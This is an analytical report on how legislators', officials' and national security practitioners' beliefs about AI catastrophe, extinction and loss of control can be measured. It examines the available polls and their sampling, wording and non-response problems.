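# Measuring what legislators and officials believe about AI catastrophe

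## What counts as a belief about AI catastrophe, and whose beliefs are at issue

In the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, leading AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic declared that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. Whether governments act on such warnings depends largely on what legislators and officials think of them, which is hard to find out. By 5 May 2026, the advocacy organisation ControlAI had got 125 UK parliamentarians (93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures) to support a statement on extinction risk. This count comes from lgonza and a co-author, who belong to a group that works with ControlAI. But no one appears to have surveyed a large random sample of legislators, in Britain or elsewhere, about how likely they think extinction is.

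The closest polls cover other topics. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), conducted by YouGov, found that 44% of UK MPs were optimistic about AI and only 23% were confident that they understood what it meant for citizens and society. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 local elected officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Its main findings concern surveillance, misinformation, jobs, democracy and regulation. Researchers therefore have to infer politicians' beliefs about catastrophe from indirect evidence, and the conclusions depend heavily on what counts as a belief.

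### Catastrophe, extinction, loss of control and superintelligence

AI catastrophe means harm from AI on the scale of mass death or worse. Extinction risk is the narrower risk that AI causes the death of all humans. An event that killed 50 million people would be a catastrophe but would leave more than 99% of humanity alive, so a person can expect an AI catastrophe and still dismiss extinction risk.

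Loss of control means that AI systems act in ways humans can no longer direct or stop. It need not kill anyone, and AI can contribute to a catastrophe while still under human control, for example by helping a terrorist design a pathogen. Superintelligence, also called artificial superintelligence or ASI, is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower level of capability, at which AI matches humans across most such tasks. Because superintelligence is a level of capability and not a harm, someone may expect it within fifteen years and think it will be safe, while someone else may think it impossible and still fear millions of deaths from AI-assisted weapons.

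The same people can give very different answers depending on which of these terms a question uses. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) questioned 111 US national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The median respondent saw a 33% chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years. 26% put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050 at 10% or higher. Most put the chance of extinction within the next 50 years below 1%, although that question had the longest time window. A journalist could truthfully report either that these practitioners see a one-in-three chance of disaster or that they think disaster very unlikely, depending on whether "disaster" includes loss of control or only extinction.

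Press coverage often uses "extinction" and "catastrophe" interchangeably. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) follows a sentence about researchers calculating the risk of human extinction immediately with odds of 10% or 20% for "AI catastrophe".

Even a single term can mean different things. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define ASI-like systems as having knowledge and intelligence well beyond humans' in every domain. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* defines its subject as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". A legislator who accepts this second definition and then agrees that superintelligence would threaten national security has conceded very little, because something more powerful than any nation threatens nations almost by definition. The meaning of "loss of control" varies too, and some of the practitioners pictured a slow erosion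 of human oversight rather than a sudden break.

### Five things that pass for a belief

Private belief is what a person thinks is true or likely, whether or not they would say so on the record. In the strict sense, the belief at issue is a *probability judgement*, an estimate of how likely a particular outcome is by a particular date. Legislators have no agreed estimate to adopt. In *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, Rough (2026) describes continuing disagreement over what the risks are and how likely they are.

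*Worry* is a feeling. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adult citizens how they felt about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious" and 47% chose "concerned". These answers can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe, and a concerned respondent may have been thinking of a job or a child's homework.

*Salience* is how much an issue matters to a person compared with other issues. A person can think an AI catastrophe is likely and still give it low salience. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in May and June 2026. In that poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. The respondents were voters, not politicians, but politicians have at least as many other things to attend to.

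A *policy preference* is a view about what government should do, and it follows from a probability only with further premises. A 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by eight billion people, is an expected loss of 80 million lives, so a legislator who thinks extinction very unlikely can consistently want strict rules. One who puts the chance at 20% may oppose a ban because they expect a rival state to build the technology anyway. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, found this kind of gap among 89 people at a Harvard book talk. Before the talk, 93% agreed that mitigating extinction risk should be a global priority, while only 57% put the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment at 40% or more. At least a third of the audience therefore supported making it a priority while putting the risk below 40%. The audience had chosen to hear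 a case for alarm, so these percentages are weak evidence of what other people believe, but they still illustrate the difference between a policy preference and a probability.

Hatz and colleagues found that Democratic and Republican local officials held similar views on most of AI's risks and benefits, yet in 2023 84% of the Democrats and 68% of the Republicans wanted government regulation. Officials can also support a policy for reasons unrelated to danger. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, warned publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quoted a ranking member (the senior minority-party member of a congressional committee) who thought Coxon was wrong. The lawmaker still backed a new select committee on AI because it would spare their own staff the work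 of learning the subject.

A *public position* is what a person says, signs or votes for where constituents, party and donors can see it. It is the easiest of the five to collect. *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026), for instance, grades public statements by members of Congress on how seriously they take catastrophic risk. Positions also vary in what they commit a person to. ControlAI's UK statement calls for binding regulation but gives no probability. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers went further and asked the prime minister to back a ban on superintelligence, which the government rejected (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

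All five can conflict in one person, as in this invented example of an MP. She thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that AI kills more than 10 million people by 2050, which is high, but she feels no dread about it, having grown up with nuclear drills. AI takes up much of her week because a developer wants to build a data centre in her constituency and residents are furious about the water supply. She privately opposes binding rules on AI developers because she expects the work to move abroad. Yet she has signed a statement calling for those rules, because 300 constituents wrote to her and two friends in the party had already signed. An observer who saw only her signature would guess correctly, by luck, that she thinks the probability is high, but would be wrong about how worried she is and which policy she prefers.

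### Whose beliefs

Elected legislators have the greatest legal freedom to speak. No court can punish a member of the UK Parliament or of Congress for words spoken in its proceedings. But party discipline, the next election, donors and the fear of looking foolish hold them back. The anonymous ranking member told Solender that people who bring such extreme predictions usually undermine "their credibility", and a lawmaker who expects colleagues to react that way has reason to keep quiet. A legislator's public words are also not always entirely their own. Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened a speech on superintelligence in January 2026 by thanking ControlAI for helping him prepare it, according to the debate record in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026).

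Legislators' staff read the briefings and often draft the speeches, but in public they speak for the member and seldom for themselves. García Martínez, a ControlAI adviser, writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that a typical UK parliamentarian has a team of two to five people. Of her 140 introductory briefings, 126 were with parliamentarians in person and 14 were with staff only. In Washington, by contrast, ControlAI had met 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 congressional offices, according to lgonza. From such meetings, an advocate learns mostly what congressional aides think, or what they suppose their bosses think.

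Ministers and political appointees have more influence over policy but less freedom to say what they believe. Under the convention of collective responsibility, a UK minister must defend the government's position in public or resign. A US president can dismiss political appointees at will. Updating the Commons on a run of incidents involving AI agents, the UK's AI minister said in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) that the ability to understand, secure and control these systems must advance with their capabilities. That is the government's position, and it doesn't reveal how likely he thinks a catastrophe is. Ministers can speak more freely after leaving office. Browne (2026), a former defence secretary, wrote in a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI that no state has an interest in a technology that "could extinguish humanity".

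Career officials advise in private and must be able to serve the next government too, so their public remarks are rare and careful. The head of MI5, Ken McCallum, warned in his 2025 annual lecture of AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". He was describing loss of control, but speakers in Parliament can easily quote him in support of extinction risk, which is a different claim.

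The chain of command and classification rules further limit what serving military officers can say, and they tend to speak most frankly after retirement. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, co-wrote the foreword to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues and called its results "not comforting". Local officials face few of these limits but have less occasion to form a view. In the survey by Hatz and colleagues, 57% of respondents thought it unlikely that they would make AI-related decisions in the next few years, and 52% felt inadequately informed to make them.

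### A simple model of who speaks

A small model helps in weighing all this evidence. Put three quantities on a common scale. Let *b* stand for the pull of private belief, that is, how strongly a person's view of AI catastrophe moves them to voice it. Let *g* stand for what they expect to gain from speaking and *c* for what they expect it to cost. The person sends a public signal, such as a speech or a signature, when

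*b* + *g* > *c*

Observers see a person's signal or silence only if someone asked or recorded that person. The variable *o* is 1 for those people and 0 for everyone else, so the evidence consists of the cases where *o* = 1.

Rearranging gives *b* > *c* − *g*, so a signature implies a minimum level of belief, which depends on the circumstances. Suppose each quantity runs from 0 to 10. An MP who would be the first to sign faces a cost of 7 and a gain of 1, and signs only if *b* is above 6. Later, when a hundred colleagues have signed and constituents are writing in, the cost is 3 and the gain is 2, so the MP signs if *b* is above 1. Once the gain exceeds the cost, even a person with no belief in the danger will sign.

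García Martínez's account fits this pattern. Staffers and MPs who saw the draft statement told her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", and the earliest supporters saw the most risk in signing. After 40 or 50 names, support became easier to win, as trusted colleagues joined and constituents' emails arrived. She takes this growth as a sign of spreading awareness. It may be, but the falling risk of signing would produce some of the same growth even if nobody's beliefs changed.

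Statisticians measure how strongly an action indicates a belief with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the action among people who hold the belief divided by its probability among people who don't. If 30% of believers and 10% of non-believers would sign a statement, the ratio is 3, and a signature triples the odds that the signer believes. If both groups would sign at the same rate, the ratio is 1 and a signature is no evidence of belief.

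The model assumes that *b* already exists, but often it does not. ControlAI says on its website that most lawmakers have never heard of superintelligent AI or its risks. Asking can also change the answer. After roughly an hour of talk and discussion, 33% of the audience that Kestin and Soares polled had raised their estimate of the risk and 7% had lowered it. A briefing that ends with a request to sign may partly create the belief that the signature records.

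Error enters such evidence at three points: who is observed, what they are asked, and what they gain by the answer.

The people with *o* = 1 are not a random sample. ControlAI has concentrated on backbench MPs and peers; lgonza counts about one ministerial meeting. The UK government publishes records of ministers' meetings, but no comparable record exists for MPs or special advisers. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited through professional networks, so they surveyed a convenience sample, meaning people they could reach. They sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed surveys. If the people who replied cared more about AI than those who did not, that difference would also skew the results, an error called non-response bias.

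A question's wording can hide differences in belief. Kestin and Soares's question, adapted from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, covers human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so someone who expects everybody to die and someone who expects humanity to live on under machine rule would give the same answer. Kestin and Soares also told respondents to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. A legislator who expects governments to step in could answer 50% on that assumption and 10% without it.

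Incentives can push people's answers in either direction. Pressure may lead people to state views they do not hold (preference falsification) or leave many of them sharing a view that each thinks is rare (pluralistic ignorance). The stakes for US politicians include money. According to García Martínez, technology companies and investors were mobilising up to $200 million before the 2026 midterms to unseat politicians they saw as insufficiently supportive of AI development. Confidential surveys reduce both *g* and *c*, though not to zero. Sixteen of the 111 practitioners answered in an interview, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the wish to make a good impression may have affected their answers.

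## Surveys of legislators and their staff

Anonymous questionnaires should avoid most of the pressures on public statements. Pollsters have surveyed British MPs, US state legislators, congressional aides and local officials about AI, but most of the questions were about regulation, general optimism or the respondents' own use of AI. None of the published polls of these groups appears to have included questions about extinction, loss of control or superintelligence, and there seems to be no poll of the European Parliament or the German Bundestag on those subjects.

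The questions would not be hard to write. Jain reported what voters thought about human extinction, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked about loss of control in their survey of national security practitioners, 17% of whom had worked in or for Congress. But firms that advise companies on forthcoming laws often pay for polls of politicians, which probably explains what the pollsters ask.

### How a poll of politicians is run

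A legislature is small enough for a pollster to write to every member. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff tried this for *How New Issues Become Polarized*. In December 2021 they emailed 7,355 US state legislators, and 129 took part, a response rate just under 2%. Congressional staff respond only slightly more often. For the Congressional Management Foundation's *State of the Congress 2024*, researchers invited more than 2,700 senior aides and received 138 completed surveys, or 5%. LegBranch, a website about Congress, reports 441 responses to 8,485 questionnaires sent to staff in 2017, also about 5%.

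Other pollsters keep a panel, a standing group of people who have agreed to answer regularly. Punchbowl News (2025), a Washington news outlet, invites senior congressional staffers to sign up for its panel, The Canvass. Punchbowl News and LSG's *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2024) reports that the September 2024 edition had 135 respondents, drawn from chiefs of staff, legislative directors, press secretaries and people in similar posts. A panel is quick and lets a pollster follow opinion from month to month, but its members select themselves twice, by joining and by answering. CivicPulse, a non-profit that surveys local officials, drew random samples for Hatz and colleagues. Random sampling prevents the pollster from choosing whom to ask, but recipients can still ignore the email.

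Pollsters often weight the answers so that each party has its proper share. When the polling firm Yonder surveyed 102 British MPs for Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), 72 were Labour and 21 Conservative, leaving at most nine from all the other parties. Those parties had won 18% of the seats in 2024, so a pollster would have to count each of the nine MPs about twice to restore their share. Weighting corrects the balance between parties, but it doesn't correct for differences within a party between the MPs who answer and those who don't.

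Surveys vary in how well they protect respondents' anonymity. A university ethics board monitored the 2017 survey of congressional staff to keep identities confidential. The Gongwer-Werth poll of Ohio's state legislature is also anonymous, but it has only a few dozen respondents and the published results divide them by party, so a colleague might guess who gave an unusual answer. Some questionnaires offer no anonymity. Axios' *AI+ Government* described one that the advocacy group Public First Action prepared for candidates in the 2026 midterms, asking for their stances on national security risks from AI, among other things. The group is tied to three political action committees with money to spend on those races, so the replies are public positions and may not match what the candidates privately think.

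It is also hard to know who filled in the form. Jacobson and colleagues write that 129 "legislative offices" participated, but analyse the answers as legislators' own. An aide who opens the email may give their own view or guess at the member's. The aide can look up how the member has voted on regulation, but would usually find no record to consult if asked about the probability of human extinction.

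### British MPs

YouGov polled 108 MPs from 3 to 31 May 2023 for Appraise, a network of AI policy professionals. Of these MPs, 44% were optimistic about AI, 27% were pessimistic and 29% were unsure. Carter reports in *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI* that 45% thought AI was developing too fast, while 22% disagreed. Asked about priorities in the rollout of AI, 60% chose safety and 14% chose innovation and growth. Only 6% thought existing regulators had the skills to govern AI.

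The rest of the questionnaire suggests that MPs had more ordinary problems than catastrophe in mind when they gave these answers. Carter reports in *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do — And Not Do?* that 67% were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content and 46% with AI deciding credit scores and insurance premiums, while 57% were comfortable with AI filtering spam. An MP who put safety first may have been thinking of a constituent wrongly refused a loan. The poll is also out of date, since its fieldwork ended one day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, and the 2024 general election replaced about half of the House of Commons.

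A more recent poll, from January 2026, by Yonder for the communications consultancy Teneo included a question closer to the subject of catastrophe. Yonder showed MPs six arguments against increasing the use of AI and asked which one "would be most persuasive to MPs". Fraud and abuse was chosen by 31%, while 29% chose the argument that AI is outpacing regulation and "may do large-scale or irreversible harm in ways we cannot predict", and 17% chose the loss of middle-income jobs.

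But the MPs were predicting what would move their colleagues, not stating their own beliefs. An MP who thinks warnings of extinction are nonsense could still choose the argument about irreversible harm because a hundred parliamentarians have signed ControlAI's statement. Since every MP hears from constituents who have lost money to scammers, one who fears a catastrophe could choose fraud. The argument about irreversible harm also includes the claim that regulation is too slow, which plenty of people accept without expecting irreversible harm. Even "large-scale" harm could mean a banking crisis in which nobody dies.

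Teneo nevertheless treats the answers as MPs' own worries, and one of its charts labels them politicians' "biggest concern about AI". Teneo also presents them alongside a poll of 2,004 members of the public, 24% of whom chose unpredictable harms. But the public answered a different question, about which drawback they themselves considered most important, so the two percentages don't show that MPs are more worried than voters.

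Read literally, the question is still useful because it measures what MPs think their colleagues think, which is what pluralistic ignorance depends on. About three in ten of the 102 MPs thought that unpredictable, possibly irreversible harm was the argument most likely to sway the House. This is some evidence that by early 2026 MPs no longer regarded the subject as an embarrassment. Yonder did not test how many of them believed the argument themselves.

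### State legislators and congressional aides

Jacobson and colleagues published their survey of state legislators in January 2026, but the answers date from late 2021 and early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. They asked respondents to choose between the view that "any social and ethical risks" of AI "will not be too difficult to address" and the view that those risks "are a major concern". Most respondents (73%) chose the second view, with little difference between the parties. They also found that 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and that 96% supported "careful management" of AI, though politicians would be unlikely to reject such a mild phrase.

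The survey had no questions about catastrophe. The closest question was about autonomous weapons, for which 65% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits. The parties were also far apart on police use of AI (51% and 18%), which suggests that many respondents were applying their existing views on force and policing to a new technology. No legislators from California or Texas, the two most populous states, took part.

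Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* reports that 40 of the Ohio General Assembly's 132 members answered six questions in the Gongwer-Werth poll of 2 March 2026. Most respondents used AI in their work and thought it made them more efficient, 38% were undecided about whether the state government should use it more, and only 3% thought people should avoid AI altogether.

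With 40 respondents, 3% is one person. Among Democrats, 73% wanted federal regulation, 7% wanted state regulation and 20% were undecided, which fits 11, one and three people out of 15. Among Republicans, 28% wanted federal regulation, 40% wanted state regulation, 24% were undecided and 8% wanted no regulation, which fits seven, ten, six and two people out of 25. The "partisan divide" that Axios describes is therefore based on 11 of 15 Democrats and seven of 25 Republicans wanting federal regulation. The divide may well be real, but one more reply from either party would noticeably change the percentages.

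The main source on congressional aides is Capitol Pulse, a poll run by CNCT. Its results reach the public largely through HillFaith, a Christian website aimed at congressional staff. HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs* reports that 57% of respondents favoured a "reasonable combination" of federal and state regulation and 37% wanted federal regulation alone. HillFaith does not say how many aides responded. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026), which relayed the result on 3 February, puts the number of aides on Capitol Hill at 12,000.

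HillFaith's *Congressional Aides Nearly Unanimous Feds Should Regulate AI* reports that 86% of responding aides preferred government to private industry as the regulator of AI. It describes this figure as the average of 77% among aides to Republicans and 96% among aides to Democrats. That average would equal the overall share only if the same number of aides from each party had responded. The paper also reports that 88% of aides over 30 and 94% of younger aides preferred government. The overall share can't be lower than the share in both age groups, so either some of these figures are wrong or many respondents did not give their age.

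Other Capitol Pulse questions are no more relevant to beliefs about AI catastrophe. HillFaith's *Dem Aides Lead Opposition to Govt. AI Equity Stakes* reports that 63% opposed government ownership of shares in AI companies. HillFaith's *Hill GOPers More Likely than Dems to Use AI at Work* reports that 56% used AI regularly or sometimes.

A much larger poll, by the consultancy Penta Group, covers some of the same people. Between 3 February and 20 April 2026, it surveyed 2,060 US federal policymakers, senior staff and "key opinion formers". Congress has 535 voting members, so at least 1,525 of the respondents were not voting members of Congress. Penta Group's *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026) reports that 51% ranked AI among the three areas "in the greatest need of additional federal regulation", compared with 34% for cryptocurrencies and 27% for healthcare costs. This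 is good evidence that AI regulation had become a prominent issue in Washington. But Penta did not ask which harms the regulation should prevent, so a staffer worried about children's chatbots, electricity bills or human extinction could have given the same answer.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Hatz and colleagues asked local elected officials the same questions in the spring of 2022 and again a year later, so theirs is the only one of these surveys that shows opinion changing. ChatGPT came out between the two waves. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, with most of the increase among Republicans, whose support rose from 43% to 68%. The share of officials who expected the overall impact of AI up to 2100 to be positive fell from 37% to 22%, while the share who expected it to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

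ChatGPT was probably the main cause of the shift, but Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other influences. By the time the second wave went out in May and June 2023, thousands of people had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and the press was reporting warnings of extinction. CivicPulse drew a new sample for each wave, so the figures describe a shift among local officials as a group and can't show which individuals changed their minds.

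The survey asked about war between great powers, which could easily be catastrophic, but not about extinction or loss of control. Across the two waves, 56% of respondents expected AI to make such a war more likely, and 24% said they did not know. But the question did not measure the size of the increase. An official who thinks AI raises the chance of war from 1% to 1.1% and one who thinks it raises the chance to 30% would both have chosen "increase". The question about 2100 has a similar defect, since mass unemployment, the decay of democracy and human extinction would all count as negative.

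### What cannot be inferred from these answers

The 44% of MPs who told YouGov in 2023 that they felt optimistic may still have seen some chance of catastrophe. Hatz and colleagues note that AI researchers, in the largest survey of them, gave non-negligible probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. A person who sees an 85% chance of enormous benefits and a 15% chance of ruin could reasonably describe themselves as optimistic.

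Support for regulation is no better as a substitute for measuring belief in catastrophe. The 65% of state legislators who wanted to start regulating at once could include 90% of the legislators who expected a catastrophe and 62% of the rest, if 10% of all legislators expected one. If 40% expected one, the same total could come from 90% of them and 48% of the rest. The published result gives no reason to favour either possibility. Concern about AI also doesn't reliably lead to support for regulation. In the same survey, 70% of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, but only 38% favoured formal government rules over lighter oversight or self-regulation by industry.

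Use of AI is even weaker evidence of what legislators believe about catastrophe, because a legislator can rely on AI to summarise bills and still believe that its successors may be uncontrollable. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports that 69% of Republican policymakers in Penta's survey used AI daily, compared with 57% of Democrats, and that 13% of Democrats avoided it entirely. Teneo's poll of the British public suggests that daily users may still worry about AI. Safety and security were the leading concern among people who used AI every day, chosen by 40% of them, though that group included people worried about fraud as well as people worried about unpredictable harm.

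### How far non-response could move the results

Suppose a pollster did ask the right question. Most members would still not answer it, and simple arithmetic shows how much that matters. Let *r* be the share of a legislature that answers and *p* the share of those respondents who say yes. Let *q* be the share of the silent members who would have said yes if they had answered. The true share of the whole legislature is then

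*rp* + (1 − *r*)*q*

Suppose a share *r* of members answer a survey, and a share *p* of those say yes. The pollster doesn't know how the other members would have answered. If they would all have said no, the true share of yes answers is *rp*. If they would all have said yes, it is *rp* + (1 − *r*). These limits differ by 1 − *r*, the share of members who did not answer.

In Ohio, 40 of 132 members answered, so *r* is about 0.30. Suppose the poll had also asked about AI catastrophe and 24 respondents (60%) had said yes. The true share among all members would be 18% (24 of 132) if all 92 nonrespondents would have said no, and 88% (116 of 132) if they would all have said yes.

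The same calculation for questions that pollsters really asked gives ranges nearly as wide or wider:

| Survey | Answered | Answer | Among respondents | Possible range among all members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appraise, UK MPs, 2023 | 108 of 650 | AI is developing too fast | 45% | 7% to 91% |
| Teneo, UK MPs, 2026 | 102 of 650 | Unpredictable harms would persuade MPs most | 29% | 5% to 89% |
| Axios, Ohio legislators, 2026 | 40 of 132 | People should avoid AI | 3% | 1% to 70% |
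| Jacobson and colleagues, US state legislators, 2021–22 | 129 of 7,355 | Social and ethical risks are a major concern | 73% | 1% to 99.5% |

The extremes of the range are unlikely. For example, nobody seriously thinks that 70% of Ohio's legislators want people to avoid AI. But that judgment comes from background knowledge rather than the poll, so an analyst can narrow the range only by assuming something about the legislators who did not respond.

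Pollsters usually assume that members who don't respond resemble those who do, so that *q* equals *p* apart from chance. LegBranch did this when it reported a margin of error of 4.5 percentage points for a survey that 95% of recipients did not answer. On the same assumption, the hypothetical 60% in Ohio would have a margin of about 13 points, or a range of 47% to 73%. But the assumption holds only if legislators' opinions of AI don't affect whether they answer questions about it. That is more believable for a recurring poll that some members fill in from habit than for a one-off email about AI policy.

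Weighting by party relies on a weaker assumption, that members who did not respond resemble respondents from their own party. In the survey by Jacobson and colleagues, Republicans made up 65% of the sample but only 54% of state legislators. Autonomous weapons was one of the questions that divided the parties most, and weighting would raise the share who saw more risk than benefit from about 41% to about 45%. On social and ethical risks, where the parties agreed, the result would barely change. These corrections are worth making, but they are very small compared with a range of 98 points.

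An analyst could also limit how much the silent members are assumed to differ from those who responded. If *q* lies within 20 points of *p*, the Ohio range shrinks to between 46% and 74%. The analyst would have to justify the choice of 20 points, and none of these polls gives a basis for it. With a response rate of 2%, the final range is almost exactly as wide as the range the analyst assumed for *q*.

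The 60% in Ohio could be too high or too low, depending on who replied. If legislators who expect a catastrophe were twice as likely as others to answer, the true share would be about 43%. If they were half as likely, perhaps because they feared being identified, it would be 75%. Both scenarios are plausible. Worried members have more to say about AI, but members who find it useful may be just as keen to say so, and party leaders and committee chairs may be too busy to reply whatever they think.

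A pollster could settle much of this by following up with the people who didn't answer. If an interviewer telephoned a random 30 of the 92 Ohio members who didn't respond, and all 30 replied, their answers would give a direct estimate of *q*. The calls would be slow and expensive, but the pollster would learn more from them than from another thousand unanswered emails.

### An experiment on legislators' attention

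In an earlier study, Schiff and Schiff, the political scientists who ran the state legislator survey with Jacobson, avoided the problem of non-response by counting it as an outcome. In late 2021, working with a non-partisan think tank, they emailed about 7,300 state legislators, nearly all of those in the US. Each legislator received one of six messages, chosen at random, with an invitation to a webinar on AI policy.

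Some messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others offered expert information with fact sheets. A control message gave only basic background on the think tank and a link to its website. Schiff and Schiff also varied the subject, with some emails stressing economics and geopolitics and others social and ethical effects. They counted a legislator as engaged if someone clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

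Emails that told a story raised engagement by 30% compared with the control message, and did as well as emails with expert information. Whether the subject was economic or ethical made no difference in either party. The emails were assigned at random, so the difference in engagement must come from them, give or take random error. The 30% is a relative increase, so if 100 of every 1,000 recipients had engaged with the control message, about 130 of every 1,000 would have engaged with a story.

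The experiment also gives some evidence about who responds to emails on AI. Legislators in well-resourced legislatures engaged much more than others, as did legislators in states that had not yet passed any law on AI. The experiment measured clicks rather than completed questionnaires, but the results make it harder to assume that the 129 offices in the later survey were a random selection.

Schiff and Schiff describe the stories as just as "persuasive" as expert information, but they measured whether people clicked, registered or attended, which is weak evidence of belief. A legislator who clicks on a story has not read it yet, so the click can't show that it convinced them. A sceptic looking for something to rebut would click too, and in many offices the person clicking would be an aide. Schiff and Schiff did not ask recipients afterwards what they thought about AI, and the stories they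 describe had nothing to do with catastrophe.

An email about AI agents breaking out of a test environment might well get more clicks today than a fact sheet. To learn whether the email changed anyone's estimate of the danger, a researcher would have to survey its recipients and a comparison group who did not receive it, and most would probably not reply.

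## The 2026 survey of US national security practitioners

National security practitioners have answered questions about AI catastrophe that pollsters do not seem to have asked legislators. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili et al.), which the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) published on 2 September 2026, reports respondents' numerical estimates of the chances of loss of control, mass death and extinction, and how much risk they would accept. These are the most direct figures available on what people with government experience believe about such outcomes, but they are easy to misread, and IST's own publicity got some of them wrong.

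### Who answered the questions

IST began the project in October 2025 as the AI Risk Barometer, with support and partnership from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2025) listed "a catastrophic AI loss of control scenario" and policymakers' appetite for risk among the subjects to study. IST developed the questions between January and March 2026 with advice from the Forecasting Research Institute, which specialises in asking people for probabilities. Two of the report's four authors work there.

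IST collected the 111 responses between 30 April and 15 July 2026 from 350 invitations, a response rate of 32%, far above the 2% to 5% for state legislators and congressional aides. It recruited through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others (snowball sampling). The questionnaire had more than 70 questions and took 30 to 50 minutes, for which IST offered $150. IST kept all the answers confidential, which is weaker than keeping them anonymous. Interviewers knew the identity of the 16 people they questioned, and whoever paid the $150 would have known who received it.

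About 97 respondents (87%) were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. Among those 97, 47% had experience in the Department of Defense, 36% in the State Department, 33% in the Executive Office of the President and 21% in the intelligence agencies. About 16 (17%) had experience in Congress, too few to support any conclusion about Congress. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not say whether any of them had been members.

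### What they answered

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When AGI-like systems will emerge | Median best guess 2032; 80% expected them by 2035 |
| When AGI will give way to superintelligence | Median best guess 2038; 20 people said never |
| Probability of "AI operating outside human control within ten years" | Median 33%; middle half from 15% to 75%; 87% of respondents said 10% or higher |
| Probability of an AI-caused catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050 | 26% of respondents said 10% or higher; 40% said 5% or higher |
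| Probability of AI-driven extinction within the next 50 years | A majority said below 1% |
| How much catastrophic risk society should accept for the benefits of AI leadership | 35% said below 1%; 26% said 5% or higher; 24% were too uncertain to say |

The definition of AGI-like systems was demanding, requiring human-level knowledge and intelligence "in all domains". The 2038 median probably leaves out the 20 people who answered "never", since they gave no year. Counting them as later than any date would move the median later. In the open comments, a few respondents rejected the terms AGI and superintelligence. One wrote that the terms were not "useful constructs to inform policy", and others suspected companies of defining them to attract investment.

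Respondents split evenly on whether reliable warning signs would come before an AGI-like system, with 39% confident, 39% sceptical and only 5% very confident. Estimates of the chance of AI operating outside human control varied even more. They clustered towards the two ends of the scale, so the median of 33% lies between two groups and does not represent a typical opinion well.

Some respondents also had trouble with probabilities. For the timelines, IST asked each person for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the event. These years should run from earliest to latest, but two people gave them in reverse and 17 gave them in neither order. The team corrected the first two people's answers and kept only the middle estimate from the other 17. Each answer on control was a single figure, such as 33%, which can't be checked in this way, so nobody can tell how many of those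 answers came from people who were similarly confused.

### Losing control without a catastrophe

Most respondents evidently did not take "outside human control" to mean a catastrophe. 87% of them gave that outcome at least a 10% chance within ten years, but only 26% gave at least a 10% chance to AI killing more than 10 million people before 2050. At least three in five respondents must therefore have given 10% or more to the first outcome and either a lower figure or no figure to the second. If they had understood the first outcome as a catastrophe on that scale, the second share would have been at least as large, because the second question covers a much longer period.

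The size of the gap also limits how likely a respondent can think it is that a loss of control would lead to catastrophe. For someone who puts the chance of AI operating outside human control at 33% and the chance of catastrophe at 3%, the limit is 3/33, or about 9%, if every catastrophe they imagine begins with a loss of control. The limit is lower if some begin with a terrorist or a hostile state.

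It is less clear what respondents did picture. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sets out degrees of loss of control, from episodes people could contain to human extinction. Some respondents described a slow erosion of oversight. Respondents may also have pictured something like a program that copies itself from server to server faster than anyone can delete it. Such a program would be outside human control but might never kill anybody.

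IST has also described the question in two ways. In the report, it is about AI operating "outside human control". In the press release, Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), it is about AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it", a much stronger condition. None of the report's appendices reproduces the questionnaire, so readers cannot check which wording respondents saw. If they saw the stronger version, the median respondent gave permanent loss of control a one-in-three chance, which is surprisingly high and makes it even harder to explain why so few expected mass deaths.

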